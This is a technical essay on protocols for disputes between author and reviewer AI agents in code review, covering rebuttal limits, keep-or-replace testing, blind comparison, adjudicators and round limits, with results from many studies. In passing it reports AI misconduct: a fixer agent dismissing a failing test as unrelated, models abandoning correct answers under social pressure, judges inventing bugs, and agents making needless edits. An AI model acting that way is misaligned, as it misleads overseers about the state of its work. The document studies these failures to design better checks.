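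A protocol could also show a fresh copy of the reviewer the objection and the rebuttal together, without saying which position it had taken before. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models abandoned 31.1% of their right answers when they saw both sides together, compared with 45.2% when they got a follow-up containing full reasoning. They also corrected fewer of their wrong answers, but the gap between the correction and abandonment rates widened from about 21 to 25 points. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, and abandoned more right answers when it saw both sides together.

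None of these experiments has an author agent rebut a reviewer agent's objection to a finished patch and uses hidden tests to decide who was right. Until someone runs that trial, one rebuttal per objection seems a reasonable limit, especially since *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that removing later rebuttals made no measurable difference to a judge's performance.

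## Keeping the original and testing the revision against it

An author agent can try a change before it knows whether the objection is right, as long as it can discard the change. It can save the original, make the revision in a separate copy and have the harness run the same checks on both. The revision replaces the original only if it fixes the alleged defect and breaks nothing that worked. A mistaken objection then usually leads to a discarded edit rather than a broken program.

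### The keep-or-replace algorithm

1. The harness saves the original version, its tests and their results.
2. The harness runs the check for the alleged defect on the original. If the check passes, the objection lapses and nothing changes.
3. The author makes the revision in a copy. It may add tests, but it may not alter the ones the harness will use.
4. The harness runs the same check and all the original tests on the copy.
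5. If the check now passes, and so does every test that passed on the original, the copy replaces the original.
6. Otherwise the harness discards the copy and tells the author which tests failed. The objection stays open, because a failed repair doesn't show that the objection was wrong.

Three situations need rules of their own:

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| No test bears on the objection | Write one from the task description before making the revision. If that's impossible, compare the versions blind, and keep the original unless the revision clearly wins. |
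| A test is flaky, so its result varies although the code hasn't changed | Rerun it on both versions. If its results vary on either, ignore it. If it was the only check for the alleged defect, treat the objection as having no test. |
| The objection changes the requirement | Ask whoever owns the task to confirm the new requirement. Then replace only the tests that contradict it. The revision must pass the new tests and all the remaining old ones. |

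Tao and colleagues are stricter about the first situation. Their harness doesn't start a test-guided repair unless the test writer can produce a test that fails cleanly on the original code. For the third situation, Wu and colleagues' gates for rewritten tests are a good model because they stop an author from dropping other old requirements along with the outdated one.

The harness, not the author, should decide whether a test is flaky. Imbue's fixer, which dismissed a failing test as unrelated, couldn't have submitted its change under step 5. The harness can detect flaky tests fairly effectively by rerunning them. A test that fails at random in one run out of ten will pass on the original and fail on the revision 9% of the time, which looks as if the revision broke something. If the harness repeats both runs, the chance of getting that same pattern both times is only 0.8%.

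In the cache example, here is how the original and two possible repairs of the deletion bug would do:

| Check | Original | Revision that adds the tenant to the deletion key | Revision that deletes every tenant's user 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's deleted record is gone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A and B have separate entries | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| B's record survives when A's is deleted | Passes | Passes | Fails |

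If the project has only the first two checks, the algorithm accepts either revision. The third check is needed to reject the careless one.

The complaint about a missing test needs a slightly different comparison, because the author would be revising a test. The harness should run the old and new versions of the test on the code that still has the leak. If the new version passes, it no longer detects the leak, and the original stays.

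### How much damage the comparison prevents

The closest trial of this rule revised agents, not code under review. Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, built a loop that repeatedly changes an agent's prompts, code and tools. Each round produces one candidate, and the system runs it on the same development tasks as the current version. It then compares the results task by task and either promotes or discards the candidate. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, removing the comparison had these effects:

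| | With the comparison | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing development tasks fixed | 214 | 230 |
| Working development tasks broken | 18 | 95 |
| Success on held-out tasks | 34.2% | 35.0% |

The comparison prevented most of the breakages but didn't raise the final score, so it is most valuable to projects whose users need particular features to keep working.

*AgentDevel* also tolerates some broken tasks. On another benchmark, it promoted candidates that broke two to five tasks each and rejected one that fixed 42 but broke 28. All of these would fail step 5 above. Zero tolerance seems reasonable for a small code fix, because the author can try again. But a person might sensibly accept a revision that closes a serious security hole and breaks something minor.

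Telling the author which tests failed makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Cuadron and Gupta found that one round of naming the failing tests achieved about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. Across 20 successive requests, those bare messages also raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of runs in which something that had worked broke. The harness therefore needs to rerun the old tests after each repair.

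### Finding differences that existing tests miss

When no existing test reaches the changed code, a program can search for inputs on which the two versions behave differently. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, which does this for pull requests. A language model writes tests for the change, and Testora runs them on the old and new code. It reruns any test whose output differs, to rule out flakiness, and then asks a model whether the difference fits the stated purpose of the change.

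Testora found 19 bugs that developers had merged without noticing. One change to the scientific library SciPy was supposed to add support for more kinds of array, but it also changed the result of an entropy calculation from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Finding such differences is easier than judging whether they were intended. Only 58% of the differences that Testora flagged as unintended were in fact unintended, and it flagged only 60% of the unintended ones. Testora used models older than today's, but a flagged difference should still prompt a closer look rather than automatic rejection.

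A later system, *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026), also works out how to reach the changed code through a project's public functions. It found behavioural differences in 78.2% of 463 pull requests, averaging about 4 cents and 16 minutes each. Many of the remaining changes, such as tidying code or adding type information, were probably not meant to alter behaviour.

Sometimes the same test can't run on both versions, for example because the revision renames a function. *SemaDiff* (2026) deals with this by testing unchanged code that calls the changed parts. For the cache, the tests would call the functions that store, delete and look up records, and would ignore the format of the key.

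Generated tests can also be biased towards the version they were generated from. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that existing generators accept a test only if it passes on the code they are given. If that code is faulty, the test either misses the fault or enforces it. Tests generated from the original could therefore reject a correct repair, and tests generated from the revision could approve a bad one. The expected result for the disputed behaviour should come from the task, but the original's output is a reasonable standard for behaviour that nobody disputes.

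### Weak tests that pass bad revisions

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how many bad repairs pass weak checks. They built 73 tasks from documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. After some of these changes, a program still runs but returns something different, such as 3 instead of Priority.HIGH. For each task, they tried every repair that could be assembled from a fixed set of code fragments.

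Checks with typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one edge input, written from the release note that described the change, cut this to 6.5%. In this experiment, the stronger checks still rejected only about 1% of the correct repairs.

When models wrote whole programs, the benefit was smaller for the strongest model, GPT-5.6-luna. Among wrong programs that ran without errors on the typical input, the edge input cut the share accepted from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch.

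In a review loop, the objection can serve as the release note, because it identifies the behaviour about to change. Whoever writes the checks should try inputs close to the one in the objection, such as deleting A's record and then looking up B's. A model can probably do this. When GPT-5.6-luna wrote three inputs from only the release note and the visible requirements, 7.0% of the wrong repairs from the menu still passed. Tests that the repairing models wrote for themselves helped less, though the test writer's ability seemed to matter more than its independence.

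### Blind comparison

Sometimes both versions pass every check, for instance when the reviewer asked for a simpler structure. The harness can then run a blind comparison, in which a fresh model instance receives the task and both versions, labelled X and Y, and chooses the better one. To hide which version came from the objection, the harness has to withhold the objection, the author's reply and the commit messages, and remove code comments such as "changed after review".

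Removing the labels doesn't remove every bias. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that model judges are influenced by the order of the options and favor their own output. The harness can address the order effect by running the comparison twice, with the order swapped, and counting only a choice that stays the same.

The main evidence for showing both versions together comes from Kim and Khashabi, who drew 300 questions from each of five sets covering common sense, logic, medicine and general academic knowledge. They chose the cases so that a model's original answer was right about half the time.

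The table shows how often each model switched to an opposing answer that came as a follow-up with full reasoning, and how often it chose that answer when it saw both side by side:

| Model | Originally right, follow-up | Originally right, side by side | Originally wrong, follow-up | Originally wrong, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
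| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |

Seven of the eight models switched less often when they saw the answers side by side, whether they had been right or wrong, so this doesn't necessarily mean they judged better. A fairer measure is the gap between how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it abandons right ones. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout account for all of the average improvement in this gap, and it barely changed for the other six models taken together.

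Side-by-side comparison helped most with two models that gave in very easily. For most others, it mainly made them keep more of their original answers, including the wrong ones. Even with side-by-side comparison, the average balanced accuracy was only about 62%. These figures may not apply to patches.

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) later isolated the effect of knowing who wrote an answer. Five copies of a model each answered a question, saw one peer's answer and answered again. When two copies disagreed, the researchers counted how often a copy adopted its peer's answer and how often it repeated its own. Since the copies were identical, both outcomes should have been about equally common on average. With Qwen-32B on general exam questions, adopting the peer's answer was 61 percentage points more common. When the prompt no longer labelled which answer was the copy's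 own and which was its peer's, the difference fell to about 2 points.

Most of the models tested favoured the peer's answers, though Mistral-7B favoured its own on school maths. Removing the labels reduces both biases, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

Moving a dispute out of the conversation and into a single prompt might still let the reviewer's argument sway the model if the prompt includes it. *PARROT* (2025) summarizes the SycEval study as finding that pre-emptive rebuttals shifted answers more than rebuttals during a conversation. This is another reason to show the model only the two versions.

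Blind comparison is best kept for disputes that tests can't settle. The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study also didn't know who had written the code, and they were right only 53% of the time. They judged one implementation at a time, so the result doesn't show how well they would compare two, but it is a reason not to let a model's preference overrule a test.

### Checking settled objections again

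A later edit can bring back a defect the author has already fixed. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models chains of 20 successive requests on real Python projects. In 23–43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent's work on a later request broke a test that had passed, usually one for a request the agent itself had handled earlier.

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives an example with five versions of a function that should reject any quantity below one:

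1. The function accepts −3, and a reviewer objects.
2. A developer reformats the commented line. Nothing else changes.
3. A new check rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero.
4. The check moves to a helper function that also rejects zero, so the defect is gone.
5. Someone edits the helper, and the function accepts zero again.

If an objection counted as settled once the line the reviewer commented on had changed, this one would be closed at version 2. If −3 were the only value tested, it would be closed at version 3. Even a good test would miss the problem at version 5 if nobody ran it again.

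Alenezi's procedure, called REVAL, links each objection to a set of tests. While the tests run, it records which functions, constants and module contents they use. It reruns the tests after an edit only if any of that code has changed. If a test can't run, for example because someone renamed the function, the objection's status becomes undetermined and REVAL tries again at every new version.

Alenezi compared REVAL with simpler rules on 441 objections in small, synthetic Python histories. A false resolution means that a rule marks a defect as fixed while it is still there. A recurrence is a defect that returns after a complete fix. All but the first rule used three tests per objection:

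| Rule | False resolutions | Recurrences detected | Test runs per objection after the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled once the commented lines change | 72.9% | 5% | 0 |
| Stop testing after the first pass | 30% | 0% | 3.5 |
| Rerun the tests at every version | 11% | 80% | 8.7 |
| REVAL | 11% | 80% | 5.7 |

REVAL reached the same decision as constant retesting in every case, with 34% fewer test runs. These tests came from the same pool that defined the right answers, which helps any method that uses them. In a harder version, one AI agent wrote the tests from the comment and the original code, and another wrote the checks that defined a complete fix. REVAL's false-resolution rate in that version was 13%.

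The quality of the tests mattered more than rerunning them. REVAL and constant retesting both wrongly marked 37% of the remaining defects as fixed when the only test was the reviewer's own example. With five tests, the rate fell to about 3%. The exact 37% figure reflects the study's design, because Alenezi designed the partial fixes to pass the reviewer's example.

Some of the remaining errors came from unclear comments. For instance, the test writer and the checker disagreed about whether an email address with a "dotted domain" may end in a dot. Retesting cannot settle such a disagreement, so the reviewer should confirm what its objection covers before the author closes it.

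The 72.9% shows why the share of comments marked as resolved, as in the study by Cynthia and colleagues, is a poor measure of how many defects authors fixed. It isn't an estimate of how often developers or review sites close objections wrongly, because Alenezi constructed the histories.

### Duplicate runs and the bias toward the original

The harness can reuse its saved results for the original, so the main extra work is one full test run for each revision, plus any reruns of flaky tests. An author could save time by putting several revisions in one copy, but then one bad edit makes the good ones fail too. If each of five revisions independently has a 10% chance of breaking something, the batch passes only 59% of the time. The harness could test the batch first and split it only if it fails.

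Tracking which tests to rerun also takes time. Alenezi's tests ran in microseconds, so REVAL took about three times as long as rerunning everything. It would save time only if each test took more than about 0.4 milliseconds. Many real tests take far longer, but REVAL can't track dependencies on files, the network or the clock, so tests with those dependencies need more frequent reruns.

The bias toward the original is harder to fix. When no test applies and the blind comparison is inconclusive, the original stays. That protects correct work from mistaken objections, but it also preserves any real defect that nobody has managed to test for, such as a rare timing error. If most of a reviewer's untested objections are valid, this default does more harm than good.

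A team should therefore count originals kept because the revision failed a check separately from those kept because the checks were inconclusive. If the second count is high, the author is winning disputes by default. Better tests would help with some of these disputes, and someone needs to decide the rest.

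## Letting a third agent or a person decide

When an author and a reviewer still disagree after an objection and a reply, a third agent or a person can decide the dispute. This adjudicator takes one objection at a time and decides whether the author has to act on it. It doesn't look for new defects or edit the work.

In a vote, several agents give verdicts and the most common one wins, whatever the reasons behind it. A second review starts again from the code and may produce new objections without settling the old one. In a consensus debate, the agents talk until they agree. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a panel of judges revised their verdicts in discussion until the spread of verdicts stopped changing, and the panel was more accurate than a majority vote. But nobody on such a panel has to rule on the merits, so it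 may reach the false consensus described in *Adversarial Review*.

An agent that rules on conflicting answers can be more accurate than a vote. In *Debate, Not Voting* (2026), three models read molecular structures from images, and each was right 42–46% of the time. A plurality vote reached 52.7%, while an agent that weighed the conflicting readings reached 59.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.8. Opus also correctly identified 76 molecules that all three models had misread. In a code dispute, letting the adjudicator come up with its own answer would be a problem, because nobody would have reviewed that edit.

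### What the adjudicator sees and may decide

*ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that probe computer systems for security flaws, includes a prompt that defines the adjudicator's role well. The adjudicator comes in only when two reviewers disagree, or when a separate check finds that the evidence doesn't support a reviewer's claim. By then, neither reviewer can change its review. The adjudicator reads the scoring rules, both reviews, the results of the check, and the evidence, which has the agents' names removed. It has to correct or delete every important claim that failed the check, and it can't average "insufficient evidence" with a number.

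To settle a dispute over code, the adjudicator would need the task, the current code, the objection, the author's reply and the harness's results for any test that either agent cited. Hiding which agent wrote what is an easy precaution, though it may not always matter. In *Theoria* (2026), four models ruled on nine answers that contradicted an official answer key, and labelling the source of each answer barely changed their rulings.

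Three rulings are enough for the cache fix:

| Ruling | Dispute | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold | The reviewer objects that deletion still uses the user number alone. The harness deletes a record and looks it up, and the record comes back. | The author has to fix the deletion code. |
| Dismiss | The reviewer objects that no test covers two tenants with the same user number. The author names the test, which fails on the old code. | The test stays. The reviewer can't repeat the objection without new evidence. |
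| Undecided | The reviewer objects that the cache accepts an empty tenant name. It does, but the task doesn't mention empty names. | The code stays as it is until a person decides. |

A high share of undecided rulings may mean that the adjudicator lacks evidence, not that the disputes are hard. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 61 correct patches with only unchecked notes, it accepted 7 and marked 40 as uncertain. When they replaced the notes with official test results, it accepted all 61.

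Fixed rules can limit the damage from a bad ruling. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a passing official test overrides a model's verdict that the code fails a requirement. A contest protocol could likewise bar an adjudicator from upholding an objection when the code passes the objection's own test.

### MARS

*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts a meta-reviewer between the reviewers and the author. The system answers exam questions and maths problems. *Adversarial Review* later used it as a baseline in its code experiments.

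1. The author writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. Several reviewers, who never see one another's reviews, each return a verdict, a confidence score and reasons.
3. The meta-reviewer reads the answer and the reviews, works through the question itself, and accepts or rejects the answer. If it rejects the answer, it adds reasons, suggestions and an answer of its own.
4. An accepted answer stands. After a rejection, the author revises if it strongly agrees with the meta-reviewer, and otherwise repeats its answer.

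The prompt printed in *Adversarial Review* leaves out the author's right to insist. Even in the original, the meta-reviewer decides before the author has replied, so it settles disagreements among reviewers, not between a reviewer and the author.

Weighing reviewers' reasons helps when they agree on a verdict but disagree about why. On one physics question, both reviewers marked the author's answer wrong, but one derived the right answer and the other made a claim that the derivation contradicted. The meta-reviewer picked the derivation. A vote would have rejected the answer without telling the author which correction to follow.

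Wang and colleagues also give the meta-reviewer a reliability score for each review, computed from the probabilities that the reviewer's model assigned to its own words:

reliability = exp(average log probability of the review's tokens)

The prompt tells the meta-reviewer to trust scores above 0.8 and be sceptical of scores below 0.6. This seems risky for code review because the score measures how predictable the wording was, so a fluent, confident misreading of the code could score very well.

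The table compares accuracy and average tokens per question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.3%, 677 tokens | 47.7%, 963 tokens | 41.3%, 721 tokens |
| Majority vote over several answers | 40.7%, 2,910 tokens | 56.7%, 3,470 tokens | 41.7%, 2,840 tokens |
| Round-table debate | 47.5%, 17,083 tokens | 59.7%, 19,255 tokens | 47.0%, 13,308 tokens |
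| MARS | 48.3%, 7,903 tokens | 60.0%, 6,633 tokens | 44.0%, 5,418 tokens |

MARS was about as accurate as round-table debate and used less than half the tokens. With GPT-4o mini, it was also 43% faster, taking 49 seconds per question. But it used nearly 12 times as many tokens as a single answer from that model to gain five percentage points in accuracy. Each accuracy figure comes from three runs on 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

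None of these figures measures how often MARS overturned a correct answer. Wang and colleagues list this as an open problem, and one of their experiments suggests that MARS does overturn correct answers. When they told reviewers to be conservative or aggressive, accuracy fell in 11 of 15 combinations of model and task. They found that aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers and confused the meta-reviewer.

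### A critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on when a third party rules well. In their experiments, a strong model, the proposer, answered a problem. A critic using the same model then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments but couldn't run code. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids.

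In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer with no critic. The score is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong answers.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Tasks | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (95% interval) | Share of all tasks where the judge endorsed a wrong answer, without → with critic | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself, without → with critic |
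|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

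The critic helped in the first three pairings, mainly because the judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. It didn't make them reject more right ones. The gain for the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions, so it depended partly on the prompt.

They identify two conditions for a gain. The critic has to tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does alone, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two, so the study can't show which matters more. Claude Opus labelled which verdicts counted as checked, and no person audited its labels, but the drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be labelling noise alone.

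In one failure, a program should have printed 1 for an input of 0, but it printed 4. The critic named this input, though it got the program's output wrong. Without checking, the gpt-oss-20B judge replied that the code handled 0 as a special case, which it did not, and endorsed the program with 0.99 confidence.

#### Removing the rebuttals

In the full debate, the judge read two rounds of speeches from both sides. In a shorter version, it read only the answer and the critic's first statement. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the two versions led to the same verdict in 94–99% of cases, with no measurable difference in macro-F1. The short version was much cheaper:

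| Judge | Critic's first statement only, per verdict | Full debate, per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 30,600 tokens, $0.02, 1.8 minutes | 60,300 tokens, $0.06, 5.5 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43,400 tokens, $0.13, 4.3 minutes | 89,900 tokens, $0.49, 16.9 minutes |
| Opus 4.5 | 57,200 tokens, $0.76, 8.8 minutes | 107,900 tokens, $1.55, 24.7 minutes |

These figures leave out the cost of writing the original answer, and the times for the short version cover only the judge.

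#### Implications for authors and reviewers

A reviewer agent plays much the same part as the critic, so a team can test the same two conditions before it adds an adjudicator. Elasky and colleagues recommend such an audit on a small set of labelled cases. The adjudicator would judge labelled patches alone and then again with the reviewer's objections. If its verdicts don't improve, more rounds of argument are unlikely to help.

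The rebuttal result is weaker evidence against letting an author reply. The short version removed even the proposer's first reply, and the verdicts hardly changed. But between 67% and 97% of the critics' objections, depending on the pairing, concerned answers that were wrong, so the proposer had few mistaken objections to correct. The proposer also had no test results or project knowledge to share. An author agent that can point to a test the reviewer overlooked is better able to correct a mistaken objection.

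The study also scored only verdicts. Nobody revised an answer after the ruling, so the results can't show how much correct work an adjudicator would protect from needless changes, or whether an author could make a fix that the adjudicator ordered.

### Hearing a defence

Some systems add an agent to answer the critic. In *CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025), a grader scores a text, a critic challenges the score, and a defender looks for errors in the criticism. The grader then reconsiders the score. On a set of news summaries, the GPT-4o version's scores correlated at 0.62 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for an earlier system with a critic but no defender.

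*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) assigns advocates to each of two competing answers and has a jury of models choose between the answers. On a set of conversation questions, the jury agreed with human preferences 85.1% of the time using about 3,050 tokens, compared with 72.5% and 850 tokens for a single judge. Most of the gain came from having five jurors. Giving jurors different personas, such as an ethics professor or a business owner, added 5.7 points on subjective tasks but only 0.5 on coding, maths and factual questions.

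Both systems rate the quality of text, and giving each side a fair hearing may be the best available way to do that. When the dispute is over whether code works, running a test helps more than adding a defender that can only argue.

### The premises behind adjudication

Handing a dispute to a third party makes sense if that party is at least as accurate as the author and reviewer, makes different mistakes, and checks their claims.

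#### Accuracy on disputed cases

An adjudicator sees only the cases on which two agents disagree, and these tend to be hard. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), three models ruled on 119 cases in which another model had changed its answer, and were right in 62 (52%). With two more models added, the panel was right in 61.

Testing only on easy cases can also make a bad adjudicator look reliable. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) used two models to judge whether a reviewer's report had identified a known security flaw. On 25 records where the models agreed, both matched the researchers' decision every time. On 25 records where they disagreed, Claude Opus 5.5 matched it 21 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 4 times. A team should therefore test an adjudicator on real disputes.

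The adjudicator doesn't need to be able to do the work itself. In Elasky and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, but with a critic it misjudged 8.3% of the proposed answers. Checking a specific claim can be much easier than finding the solution. A protocol's premise should be about how accurately the adjudicator rules on the evidence it has, rather than the model's overall capability.

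#### Shared errors

An adjudicator that misreads the code in the same way as the reviewer will uphold the reviewer's mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models err together when they choose the better of two responses. They convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

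The errors of ten small open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so together the judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three carried only about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

The usual remedy is to pick the adjudicator from another model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this, finding that models from the same developer shared more errors, but accurate models also shared more errors. Hossain and colleagues tested frontier models and found about the same correlation across providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Even a different kind of judge may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident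 errors of a specialised decision model.

Errors were most independent between frontier and open-weight judges, with a correlation of only 0.07. But a panel with more independent errors can be less accurate. On one dataset, a majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. On a harder dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

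The earlier example of 100 objections, 65 of them valid, can illustrate how shared errors affect a contest protocol. The author disputes 28 of the 35 mistaken objections and about 6.5 of the valid ones. Suppose the adjudicator normally dismisses 80% of the mistaken objections it sees and 10% of the valid ones, and one in five needless edits breaks something.

| Adjudicator | Mistaken objections dismissed | Breakages avoided | Valid objections dismissed |
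|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the reviewer's | 22 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Repeats the reviewer's misreading in half of the mistaken objections | 11 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

An adjudicator that shares half of the reviewer's mistakes provides half the benefit. The rates are invented, but in this example both adjudicators do better than the earlier arrangement, in which the reviewer judged the author's reply and withdrew about three valid objections.

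#### Checking the claims

Telling a judge to check the work isn't enough, and can backfire. Elasky and colleagues originally prompted judges to trace the code themselves and to find a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution. In one case, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge invented a bug in a line that the program would never reach under the conditions the judge described. Removing these instructions raised the Qwen judge's score by about 8 points when there was no critic. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's score, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format.

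Giving the adjudicator tools seems safer. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) compared how well plain models and tool-using agents dismiss false security alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 left 23.0% of the harmless cases flagged as a plain model and 6.3% as an agent. GPT-5 improved from 20.4% to 14.1%, but DeepSeek got slightly worse, from 11.2% to 13.1%. These rates don't show how many real flaws the agents dismissed. A single test can still outweigh many opinions, as it did with the nonexistent OpenSSL flaw in Agarwal's search.

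A program can settle some disputes without a model. When a reviewer rejects code and proposes a fix, a filter built by Jin and Chen runs both versions. If both pass every test and give the same outputs on extra inputs, the fix was unnecessary and the filter overturns the rejection. The method depends on tests that cover the disputed behaviour.

### A model or a person

People are not perfect adjudicators either. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), two people independently checked batches of benchmark tasks against a written list of criteria. They agreed on 93.2% of the release decisions, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.64. The criteria for judging a disputed objection are usually less precise, so people may agree less often about those.

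Models do best as a first filter. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested them on alarms from automatic bug-finding tools at a company. The best method was 93–94% accurate and took much less time than manual review, but its recall, the share of relevant cases it caught, was below the 90% the company expects. The study concludes that models could replace at least one round of manual review but not all of it.

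*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) checked every flagged case by hand because no automatic method was precise enough. Giving an adjudicator more code doesn't always improve its decisions. A model that saw a few lines around each suspected flaw confirmed 90.5% of the real flaws, and 60.0% of the cases it confirmed were real. When it saw the whole function, it confirmed only 63.5% of the real flaws, and 66.5% of the cases it confirmed were real.

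A person has a clearer advantage when the dispute is about what the task requires. Elasky and colleagues used models to audit BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found quality problems in 646. The most common problem was an ambiguous description. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. From 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test required nine. A model can argue well for either number, but only the person who set the task knows which they wanted.

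A model is cheaper and faster than a person. A ruling by Opus 4.5 on one critic's statement cost $0.76 and took about nine minutes. Suppose an engineer needs 15 minutes at $80 an hour, so a ruling costs $20, and that the model gets 15% of rulings wrong and the engineer 5%. Over 100 disputes, the engineer costs about $1,920 more and makes ten fewer mistakes. The engineer is worth the extra money if a wrong ruling does more than about $190 of damage, not counting the time the agents spend waiting. A needless edit to an internal script probably costs less than that, while a leak of one customer's records to another could cost far more.

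## Round limits, deadlock and escalation

A dispute can continue after a rebuttal, a retest and even a ruling, because the author may get a repair ordered by the adjudicator wrong. A contest protocol therefore needs a rule for when to stop and another for what happens to the work then.

### Four endings

| Ending | In the cache example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with evidence | The deletion test now passes, and the reviewer closes its objection | Accept the work |
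| Agreement without evidence | The reviewer drops the deletion objection because the author sounds sure | Run the missing check |
| Deadlock | The author keeps naming its test, and the reviewer keeps saying that no test exists | Get a ruling |
| Oscillation | The author adds the tenant to the deletion key, removes it after a complaint from an old caller, then adds it again | Stop editing and settle the requirement |

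A log that records only "finished" doesn't show how the loop ended. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) recommends that every agent loop end in a named state: success, no-op (nothing needed doing), blocked, stalled or exhausted. An exhausted budget should never count as success. Macedo examined 50 public loop designs and found that 74% named their end states.

Oscillation can happen even when nobody has found a fault. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, gave five models 60 clean Java programs. A simulated user asked them ten times to refactor the code (restructure it without changing what it does), without identifying a fault. The models left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the 50 smaller programs, GPT-5.4 added and later removed an average of 13 classes, methods or similar elements per program. Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped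 editing after about three turns on average, but as the requests continued it went on to change 6.7 times as many lines as the original program contained.

The test was deliberately extreme, and reviewer agents usually name a fault. But a protocol can't rely on the author agent to stop by itself, or treat an edit as a sign that the code needed one.

### What a round limit guarantees

The harness enforces a round limit by counting rounds and stopping the loop at the limit, whatever the agents have written. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, proves that a loop with such a counter ends even if the drafts are adversarial. The proof doesn't depend on what the drafts say, so it can't guarantee that the last one is correct, or even better than the first.

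In Shrivastava's experiment, later drafts often weren't better than earlier ones. A small model wrote answers to 60 questions about Wikipedia passages, and a copy of it criticised them for six rounds. The first drafts scored 0.700 on average and the sixth 0.670, a difference that could be chance. Picking the best draft for each question would have scored 0.785, but none of the stopping rules could identify those drafts. Under the rule that waited for the critic's approval, every run still lasted six rounds. One caveat is that the same small model did the scoring. Another is that short factual answers leave little room for improvement, so code with a real bug may gain more from revision.

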